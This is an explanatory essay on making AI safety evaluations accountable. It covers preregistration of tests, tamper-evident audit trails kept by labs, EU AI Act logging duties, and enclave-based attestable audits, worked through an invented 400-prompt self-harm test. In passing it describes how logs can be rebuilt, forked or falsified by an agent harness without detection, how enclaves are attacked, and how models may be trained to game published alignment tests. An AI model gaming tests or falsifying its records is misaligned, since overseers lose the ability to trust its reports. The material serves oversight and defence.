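In psychology, registered reports confirm their hypotheses much less often than ordinary articles do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. Results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

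Part of the gap may come from the choice of subject. Researchers may prefer a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance when they repeat somebody else's disputed experiment. But 96% is hard to believe on its own. If 90% of psychologists' hypotheses were true, and their studies detected a true effect 90% of the time, the expected share of positive results would be

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.05=0.815.$$

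Even with both of these generous assumptions, the figure is well below 96%. Selection by journals or by the researchers themselves must account for much of the gap.

A change in medicine was just as large. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

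Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on at least one outcome that they measured but hadn't named as primary. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they might have reported a success in almost half of the trials.

Kaplan and Irvin nevertheless say that their study can't show that registration caused the decline. Every trial after 2000 was registered, so anything else that changed around then could be the cause. They found that later trials used placebos about as often as earlier ones, which counts against a change in placebo use as the explanation. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments with less to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

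Registered reports also seem to be better papers. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable articles on 19 criteria. The registered reports averaged higher on all 19, substantially for the rigour of the methods and slightly for the novelty of the question. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so the difference isn't simply that more careful people choose the format, though the same person may still choose it for their more careful projects. Only an experiment that randomly assigned studies to a format could rule that out, and Soderberg and colleagues called for one.

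### Plans that nobody followed or checked

A registered plan restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared the two for articles that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basics such as the statistical analysis.

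Of the 27 studies that remained, two had followed their plans and one had disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose. These deviations most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12). Changing either can turn a null result into a positive one. Some deviations were harmless. For example, one team recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake and disclosed the error.

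Later checks were hardly more encouraging. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of its sample, had kept to the plan or disclosed every change. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the psychologist Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistrations and registered reports for studies of the brain's electrical activity. Only 92 had led to published papers, and 15 of those had fully followed the plan. Clayson thinks the usual reason is lack of time, not fraud.

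*A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* argues that deviations from the plan are easier to spot in a registered report, because reviewers assess the plan and then the finished article. With ordinary preregistration, there may be nobody responsible for checking.

Medicine had the same problem despite stronger rules. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals as they were published. All five journals had endorsed a standard requiring authors to report their registered outcomes and explain any changes. The trial reports omitted 354 registered outcomes and added 357 new ones without identifying them as new, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.

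Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months, and some journals published none. In a companion paper, the team analysed the replies from the trials' authors. Some thought it acceptable to choose outcomes after a trial had begun. Others attacked the team, or argued that readers should simply trust the people who ran the trial. These were experienced researchers, writing in journals with a public rule and a public registry. An evaluator who catches a lab or another evaluator switching outcomes shouldn't expect a better response.

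A claim of preregistration can be wrong, even in a paper about its benefits. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study by John Protzko and colleagues, several of them prominent advocates of preregistration. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 of their own new findings and succeeded in 86% of attempts. The authors credited methods that included preregistration and said they had preregistered their analyses. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked the project's public files and found no advance plan for the analysis behind the main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors agreed that the statement about preregistration was wrong, but disputed the editors' other concerns.

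The critics could make a specific accusation because the plans were public and dated. The journal's reviewers could have opened the same files before publication.

### Preregistered tests of AI systems

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". That was a little too strong by the end of 2026, but there are still few examples.

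Gringras registered the study on OSF before collecting data. It analysed 60,112 answers to measure how six models' scores on safety tests changed when software broke their work into steps or had a second copy of the model criticise it. The paper includes a table of departures from the plan, such as an extra model, a different statistical method and a wrong limit on the length of answers. A more basic mistake was that the registered questions on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras filed an addendum with new questions and kept the old ones as a control. A first-stage reviewer might well have caught that mistake.

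Gringras used an AI model to judge whether answers were proper refusals. Using a simple keyword search instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

The most similar published study to the 400-prompt test is Gringras's *IatroBench* (2026), which covers 60 registered medical scenarios, 11 of them mental health crises. It scores a chatbot for both dangerous advice and dangerous omissions, such as refusing to help someone who is about to run out of a drug they can't safely stop. Its two AI graders disagreed widely about omissions. Of 551 answers that the more detailed grader marked as leaving out something important, the other gave 477 a score of zero harm. Two physicians who used the less detailed grader's rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the problem to those rules, which limit the penalty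 for a refusal that refers the user to usable help. Registering a scoring rule would also lock in any flaws it has.

A lab can preregister too, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In March 2026 they registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in each of 20 ways once the public was using it. After the release they improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

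Williams and colleagues then found and corrected two errors in the figures they had registered for comparison. Both errors had made their method look better. For the comparison with an older kind of test, the corrections raised the p-value (how often chance alone would produce an advantage that large) from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they wrote that the result should no longer count as confirmatory because they had made the corrections after seeing the data. Their primary hypothesis, that the forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous model, failed. Outsiders can check the dates and the forecasts but not the outcomes, which come from private conversations on OpenAI's servers.

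Other tests show that "preregistered" can describe very different practices. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their plan before collecting data, and their software stopped the run if the service returned an unexpected model identifier. The plan for *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) was a set of dated entries in the researchers' own private repository, whose history was available on request. This is much weaker because whoever controls a repository can rewrite its dates. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, had no registered protocol, according to its reporting checklist.

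Several proposals would make registration more common. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not, and wants funders to consider requiring it for grants. *Evaluation Cards* would have evaluators say whether they published a plan before they finished building the test. This deadline is earlier than Vaccaro's, which falls just before data collection, and the plan would cover the choice of prompts as well as the analysis.

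### What to fix in the 400-prompt test

Vaccaro's template asks for exact wording and exact versions, since a small change to a prompt can change the answer. A plan for the invented test might fix these points:

| Choice | What the plan says | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of all 400, and the rule for removing a faulty one | Dropping prompts that drew safe answers |
| Model version | The exact identifier and route; stop if the identifier changes | Mixing two versions |
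| Repeats | Ten per prompt; one retry after a technical error, none after a refusal | Asking again until something dangerous appears |
| Grader | Two clinicians working separately, with a third to settle disagreements | Switching to a stricter grader |
| Definition of danger | The answer names a method of self-harm, except to help the user avoid it | Loosening the definition after reading the answers |
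| Threshold | The chatbot fails if 20 or more prompts draw at least one dangerous answer | Deciding afterwards what counts as alarming |
| Earlier trials | Every prompt and model tried while preparing the test | Hiding a search for prompts that work |

If the evaluator used an AI model as the grader, the plan would need its version and its full instructions.

The threshold deserves some arithmetic before anyone commits to it. Twenty prompts out of 400 is 5%. If every answer carries the same risk $p$, ten attempts reach that level when

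$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.05,$$

which gives $p\approx0.0051$, or about one dangerous answer in 195. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the evaluator means to fail a chatbot at that rate. The evaluator may have a good answer, given how many people talk to it, but should give it before the count comes in.

The last row of the table relies on honesty. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying hundreds of versions. Vaccaro is right about the temptation, but an AI evaluator can still secretly run the experiment before registering it, which a medical researcher could hardly do with a trial on 5,000 patients.

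### Models that change during review

Journals may take months to review a plan, and by then the lab may have withdrawn the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes making use of this turnover. The researcher prepares the study on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible one to appear. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the researcher registers the study, nobody can rehearse on it. Across four large companies, between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model would have been 10.3 days.

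They tested the idea with two questions with known answers. One asked models whether an AI had written peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably written by people. The other asked which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, where the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 ways of asking and looked for ones that produced a false effect. When they repeated those on the next model, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the preregistered part of the study, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

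The diary result doesn't show that changing the model did much to make false effects disappear. Each run used 100 pairs of days, and a run counted as a false effect if at least 53% of the answers favoured the second day. A fair coin would come up heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. If the answers were close to coin tosses, about 69% of the false effects would have disappeared on any second attempt, with the same model or a new one. The observed figure was 72.7%, only slightly higher. The argument that nobody can rehearse on an unreleased model doesn't depend on this result.

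Registered reports suit general claims about chatbots better than accusations against one of them. If a version gave a teenager dangerous advice in March, testing its successor in June can show whether the problem persists, but not what happened in March. To test the version in use, an evaluator may have to settle for ordinary preregistration and run the test the same day. Two or three outside experts could review the plan within a week, but without a journal's promise to publish.

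### Harms that nobody predicted

Many of the worst failures come as a surprise, for example when a tester follows up on an odd reply and finds something no one would have planned to test for. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should mostly form hypotheses and find creative ways to test them, because the science of AI risk is so young.

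The *Registered Reports Guidelines* already let authors add any unplanned analysis, provided that the reviewed plan stays intact. Authors report these additions as exploratory, meaning that the data suggested them, so readers know that there may have been many other places to look.

An exploratory finding can then become the hypothesis for a second test. Suppose 9 of the 400 prompts use teenage slang, and 6 of those 9 draw dangerous answers. The evaluator noticed the pattern only after reading the answers, and 400 prompts contain hundreds of possible patterns. So they publish it as exploratory, write 100 new prompts in slang, register a prediction and test again. The second result deserves far more weight than the first, and the delay may be only a few days. If the danger looks serious, the evaluator should warn the lab without waiting for the second test.

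Researchers can register even an open-ended search. One hypothesis Williams and colleagues registered was that no new kind of misbehaviour would turn up in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. They had to say in advance how they would look for misbehaviour and how common it would have to be to count against the hypothesis, but not what kind it would be.

When investigators can't register their methods in advance, as with an unexpected incident, publishing their evidence and methods afterwards can partly make up for it. Cotra wants investigators to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views, and describes METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a partial success. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Readers of such a report can judge the reasoning, but they can't tell how many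 other lines of inquiry the investigators tried.

### Labs that train for the test

A public plan gives the lab time to prepare. Its engineers could train the chatbot on the 400 prompts, or add a filter that recognises them, and the chatbot would pass without being any safer for other users. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether labs' training has merely taught models to game published alignment tests.

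The simplest reply is to seal the plan by logging its hash, then open it after the test. But if the whole plan is sealed, the lab can't object to the method until it has seen the result, which loses much of the benefit of early review. It might be better to seal only the prompts. The evaluator could show the lab the definition of danger, the grading rules and the threshold, and record the lab's objections before the test. A lab that had accepted the definition then would find it awkward to reject it after seeing the result. If the lab responded by training its chatbot never to explain methods of self-harm, that would also protect users.

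Reviewers have to see some prompts to judge whether they are fair, but experts in the field often have ties to a lab. They could review 20 samples and the recipe for writing the rest, which might specify the ages of the imagined users, how openly they mention suicide and how long each conversation runs. The evaluator would then write the real 400 and seal them before testing. Anyone repeating the test in June should write new prompts from the same recipe, because by then the lab may have found the first 400 in its own logs.

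## Audit trails kept by the lab

In the invented example, the lab says the evaluator tested an old version of its chatbot. Only the lab has the records that would settle this, however carefully the evaluator recorded the test. They would show which version answered each request, which filters were active that afternoon, and whether any employee had already reported a fault. Whether an outsider should believe those records in June depends on how the lab has kept them since March.

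An ordinary log is a file or database table that software adds to as it runs. Engineers use it to find faults, and anyone with the right password can change a line without leaving a trace in the file. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of what a system and its operators did, kept for later inspection. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that it also be tamper-evident and include people's decisions alongside technical events.

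One example is an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was running, which hidden prompt and settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anyone had since made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. An audit trail would put it in one sequence. It would also show when the bank learned of a complaint, who looked into it and what they decided.

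### A chain of five entries

Suppose the lab's trail for 3 March contains these entries:

1. 09:00. Version 5.2 goes live.
2. 11:30. An engineer turns off the self-harm filter for long conversations.
3. 14:10. Prompt 212 arrives and the chatbot answers.
4. 16:45. An employee opens an incident report about the filter.
5. 17:20. The engineer turns the filter back on.

A *hash chain* ties each entry to everything before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the usual rule:

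$$h_0=0,\qquad h_j=H(h_{j-1}\,\|\,e_j).$$

Here $e_j$ is the $j$-th entry and $h_j$ is its link, which the software stores beside it. If somebody rewrites entry 2 to record that the filter stayed on, the correct values of $h_2$ through $h_5$ change. A checker who recomputes the links finds the first mismatch at entry 2.

Kao also proves that, in practice, two different histories can't end in the same link. If they did, a checker could walk back from the shared ending to the first step where the inputs differed. Those two inputs would have the same hash, and nobody knows how to construct such a pair.

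Nakrani (2026) tested *AuditWeave*, a small software library for tamper-evident audit trails, with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps. The library's check caught all of them, which Nakrani notes follows from how the trail is constructed. But the simulated tamperer changed entries without repairing the links between them, and a real tamperer who controls the file can recompute every link after an edit. In Nakrani's timings, recording 100,000 entries took about 39 microseconds each, so rebuilding a chain of that length would take about four seconds.

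The end of a chain is weak even against a careless tamperer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, attacked a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the plain chain did not reveal edits and deletions at the last one, because no later entry depended on it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same gap and explains that nothing records how long the chain should be. Replaying the links therefore shows that nobody has truncated the log only if the checker already knows the last link or the number of entries. Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that replaying the links rules out truncation.

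The remedy is to send the last link to someone outside the lab. Suppose the lab sends $h_5$ to an outsider at midnight on 3 March:

| What happens | Lab keeps the chain alone | Outsider holds the midnight link |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 the next day and leaves the links | Caught | Caught |
| Someone deletes entry 5 the next day | Missed | Caught |
| Someone edits entry 2 the next day and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Caught |
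| Someone edits entry 2 at 22:00 on 3 March and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed |
| The engineer turns off the filter and logs nothing | Missed | Missed |
| The engineer logs "filter on" while it is off | Missed | Missed |

### Keys that the computer erases

The fourth row leaves a gap between writing an entry and sending the link. *Forward-secure logging*, which Bellare and Yee described in 1997 and Schneier and Kelsey developed in a 1999 paper on audit logs for computer forensics, narrows it. The logging computer has a secret key that changes with every entry:

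$$t_j=\mathrm{MAC}_{k_j}(h_j),\qquad k_{j+1}=H(k_j).$$

The tag $t_j$ is the same kind of code that protects messages in a web session. After writing the tag, the software computes the next key and erases the old one.

If an intruder takes over the computer at 18:00, after entry 5, the only key left is $k_6$. The intruder would need $k_2$ to rewrite entry 2, and getting it from $k_6$ would mean running the hash function backwards. A trusted person who has kept $k_1$ in a safe can derive all the later keys and check every tag. The intruder can still write false entries from 18:00 onwards, because they can derive all the later keys from $k_6$.

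This protects a lab from intruders much better than it protects the public from the lab. A lab that generated $k_1$ and kept a copy can rewrite the whole day's log, and nobody can prove that it didn't keep one. If an outsider generates the first key instead, the outsider can also forge tags, since the same key makes and checks them. Signature schemes whose private key changes in a similar way avoid this second problem because checking a signature takes only the public key, but the lab still has to erase its old private keys.

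### Anchoring the chain outside the lab

Settling a dispute with the lab itself therefore depends on an *anchor*, a copy of the latest link kept outside the lab. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, everyone still has to trust the operator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, has a function that returns the latest link so that operators can store it in a transparency log or in locked storage.

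A lab has less time to rewrite its log undetected if it publishes hashes of the entries more often. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches and put one hash for each batch on a public blockchain. With one entry a second and batches of 100, an intruder or a dishonest operator has at most 100 seconds to change an entry before the hash is published. They estimate that 100,000 entries would cost \$6,885 on the main Ethereum network, or \$2.30 on a network built on top of it. They acknowledge that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the two sides have agreed in advance on whom to trust.

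Each anchor also needs to include the operator's name and a batch number. Otherwise the lab could keep two chains, one with the filter off and one with it on, timestamp both, and produce whichever suited it in June. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only anchoring exposed a forked history, because each branch was internally consistent. Under their rule, if one operator anchors two hashes for the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Independent witnesses could enforce a similar rule without a blockchain.

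It is also difficult to disclose only part of a hash chain. To verify one prompt against the anchored link, an auditor needs the hashes of all the entries that follow it, possibly millions. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach proposed tree-based logs, which replace that list of hashes with a short inclusion proof, as in certificate logs. The lab can then show an auditor one entry without handing over other users' conversations.

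### What the lab never wrote down

None of this helps with the last two rows of the table. Zhao illustrates the first of these with a firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, a separate system, lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or an employee may have sent it from the same account.

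Zhao then gives a short proof that no cryptography on the agent's side can close this gap. Two histories can have identical logs even if the log is complete in the first but omits an action that broke the rules in the second. Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict on both histories, so a verdict of "the rules were kept" would be wrong for the second. An anchor doesn't help, because the missing action changes neither the chain nor the anchor, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

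A lab's own audit trail is much stronger evidence against the lab than in its favour. If the lab says that its filter was on all day, one genuine entry showing it off is enough to disprove the claim. But a full day of entries showing the filter on can't prove that it was, if the lab wrote all of them.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose falsified records of coding agents' runs. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages to the model, carries out its commands and usually writes the only record. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record as it ran. The harness left out a reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

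Records can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's replies from its record in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when a reply contained a request for several actions, the harness rejected it and saved neither the request nor the rejection. The remaining record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

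Comparing a record with a second, separately kept one exposed alterations far better than careful reading did. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in a record, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The second record came from a separate program that logged the traffic to the model and the processes that the agent started. On a set of runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the only discrepancies were replies that SWE-agent really had dropped.

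They also checked their second record of 708 model calls against the copies stored by the company that provided the model, and every one matched. That is good evidence in a dispute with whoever runs the agent, but it would not help in a dispute with the model's developer, who holds those copies.

The evaluator's saved copy, with its request numbers, is the best second record of the prompts and answers in the 400-prompt test. If the lab's trail contains 3,900 of the 4,000 requests, comparing it with the evaluator's copy will show which 100 are missing. No outsider has a second record of the filter's settings. Hardware attestation could show that the software recording those settings was a known, unmodified version, but an engineer might still find a way around the attestation.

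### What the designs for AI systems cost

Hashing and signing take very little time compared with generating an answer. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request, or 0.02% of a model call that lasts one second. The protection in Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds about 27 microseconds per event. They give the added time as 48 microseconds, but that is the total time to record an event, including the 20 that plain logging takes.

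Waiting until each record is safely on disk slows the system down. Software usually holds data briefly in temporary memory before it reaches the disk, and a crash during that time destroys it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that checks each request against a rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record was already on disk. Without waiting for the disk, the prototype had a typical delay of 142 microseconds and handled 27,193 requests a second. When it waited, the delay rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 requests a second. A chatbot's user wouldn't notice a 16-millisecond delay, but a service with 10,000 requests a second would need about 42 machines running at that rate.

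An outside evaluator with 4,000 receipts could ask the lab for the matching records, and the lab would have to explain any it couldn't produce. Beshane admits that the operator could still leave out requests before sealing a batch, sign two conflicting histories or restore an older copy of the whole log. Receipts also don't prove which model ran. Beshane's earlier paper reported speeds that its released prototype didn't reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system and registered the new benchmark in advance.

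| Design | Time to record one event | What its authors tested it on | A limit they admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | "Modest", with no measurements | Their own library and a sample log | The order of events doesn't prove what caused what |
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds | The author's own library | Someone can rebuild an unanchored chain |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds | Simulated agents and five real SWE-agent runs | Actions may bypass the recorder |
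| Beshane | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds to disk | The author's own prototype on one machine | The signer can show different histories |

All three sets of timings come from the designers' own software. Bindschaedler and colleagues went slightly further by replaying 38 events from real agent runs, but they wrote both the simulated accidents and the questions investigators were supposed to ask. Abak's format has had more outside attention. One independent programmer wrote software that produces records in an older version, and another wrote a checker for the newer version, which gave the expected verdict in 17 of 18 cases. Nobody outside the project has yet produced and checked records in the same version, and Abak didn't measure speed.

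As with signed answers, the cost is probably too low to explain why labs don't offer such records. A lab that anchors its trail every hour also can no longer correct it quietly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the logs must help to identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Article 12 lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

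Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues also read it as omitting cryptographic protection, so an ordinary editable log could probably satisfy it. Technical standards may require more, but according to Zhao, two on logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still unfinished in September 2026.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum under Article 26(6) for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If these rules applied to the invented test, the lab could delete its 3 March logs in early September. The logs could then be gone before a lawsuit was filed the following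 year, unless somebody had already asked the lab to preserve them.

If a bank and the lab each keep logs of the same system, an investigator can compare the two sets. The comparison is less reliable than it seems if the lab's software wrote both. None of the three articles gives an outside evaluator the right to see either set.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about suicide, so the lab in the example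 may never have to comply with these articles.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs will be inadequate even where the law applies. Many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system, for example over who was supposed to check an answer, and a list of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture this confusion.

### Deleting a conversation without breaking the chain

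Other laws can override the six-month minimum, and Article 19 names data protection law in particular. A person who confided in a chatbot may want the conversation deleted. In a simple chain, removing the text of entry 3 makes every later check fail, so the lab would have to choose between the user's privacy and a valid trail.

*aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping the encrypted text outside the chain, with only its hash inside. When the retention period ends, the software wipes the text, leaves the row in place and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes its check, and anyone can see that the system made a decision at 14:10 and what the outcome was, but the text can't be recovered.

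Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. The software derives these keys from a shared key for the whole batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the shared key can derive the deleted key again. To erase the event, the lab has to destroy or replace the shared key. A court that obtained the shared key could also read the entire batch.

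The lab should add a random value to each message before hashing it, as in a commitment, so that no one can guess a short message from its hash. It should destroy that value along with the text. Abak points out that identifiers that stay the same also leak information, because they let a reader connect one person's records across systems and over time. It is unsettled whether wiping keys counts as erasure under European privacy law, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveal.

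Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about a conversation instead of its text wherever possible, and logging who looks at the trail. This protects users, but a trail without the text can't show what the chatbot told them. If a family is trying to find out what a chatbot told their child, the lab may have the only copy of the conversation. Courts can order a lab to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete, but only once there is a case.

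A lab can also use privacy as an excuse to delete embarrassing records. This is riskier for the lab if the audit trail logs deletions. If the evaluator's notice arrived on 5 May and the lab deleted the answer to prompt 212 the next day, the chain would include the date of the deletion.

The evaluator's own test is an easier case because the 400 people in the prompts are fictional, so no one's private information is at stake. In the notice of 5 May, the evaluator can list its 4,000 request numbers and ask the lab to keep the matching entries, along with its records of every change to the model and its filters on 3 March, until the dispute is over.

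## Proving that a test was run as stated without revealing the model

The lab's audit trail may name the version that answered on 3 March, but an outsider can't check what the name refers to without the model's weights, which labs keep secret. The evaluator has to keep the 400 prompts secret too, because a lab that sees them in advance can train its chatbot on them. Two techniques let the two sides run a test anyway and give outsiders evidence that they ran it as described. One uses a processor that seals off part of its memory, and the other uses zero-knowledge proofs. Both require the lab to supply the model, so they suit tests that the lab has agreed to or a regulator has ordered, but not a journalist's surprise test.

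### Running the test inside an enclave

An *enclave* is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware *measures* the software inside by hashing it. Hardware attestation, a signed statement of that measurement, lets an outsider check that the enclave is running a particular published program.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied this to safety tests. Under their protocol, the 400-prompt test would go as follows:

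1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The lab and the evaluator check the statement. The lab encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the evaluator does the same with the prompts and the grading code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest.
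4. The grading code outputs one overall result, such as 7.75%. The hardware signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the prompts and the grading code, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.

If the lab later complains that the evaluator switched to harsher prompts, the hash in the log can show whether it did. But a single number is otherwise hard to contest, because the lab can't point to an answer it thinks the evaluator misjudged. The clinicians who grade the answers also can't work inside an enclave. For this test, it would be better for the enclave to sign a hash of each prompt and answer and release the transcripts to the clinicians. The lab might resist, because more output gives a malicious program more room to leak the weights.

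Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept network traffic, copy the machine's memory or restore it to an earlier state, but they exclude attempts to stop the service. A lab that hosts the machine could therefore cut the connection before an unwelcome result reaches the log, blame a fault and try again. If the evaluator had logged the test in advance with a number and a due date, the log would at least show that the result was missing.

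### The price of an enclave, and the trust it needs

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), so the researchers *quantized* the model, meaning they stored its weights at lower precision (4 bits each). They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on similar processors without one, and \$0.12 on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. (The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the processors without an enclave. The paper's own prices put the enclave's ratio at about 48.) If the 4,000 answers in the invented test averaged 200 tokens, generating them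 would take one such machine five days and cost about \$46. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Quantizing also changed the model under test. The quantized model in the enclave answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized model on the GPU, which also had a different context size. The protocol can prove that the smaller model came from the original, because an enclave can also do the quantizing. Schnabl and colleagues say this would convince others that auditing the smaller model is "a valid approximation". This overstates the result, because the proof doesn't show that both models would give a suicidal teenager the same answer.

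Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have published attacks on enclaves that recover secrets from side effects an outsider can observe, interfere with the enclave's memory, or interrupt its work. An attack might expose the weights or the prompts, and anyone who obtained the signing key could attest to a test that never happened. The signed statement identifies the firmware and software, so a checker can reject versions with known weaknesses. The two sides could also repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers and let readers decide which to trust, but then a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or prompts.

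### Signed records of each grading decision

An enclave can also record how somebody graded each answer. Bicakci (2026) designed such a record in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency wants to hide its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied the rules it had declared. Bicakci hasn't built a prototype or measured the design's cost.

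For each application, the enclave would sign a bundle containing the scores, a timestamp, the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, and hashes of the original file, a cleaned-up version of its text, the full input to the model and the output. The agency would publish hashes of the approved model and rules beforehand, so an appeals board could check whether the agency had used them.

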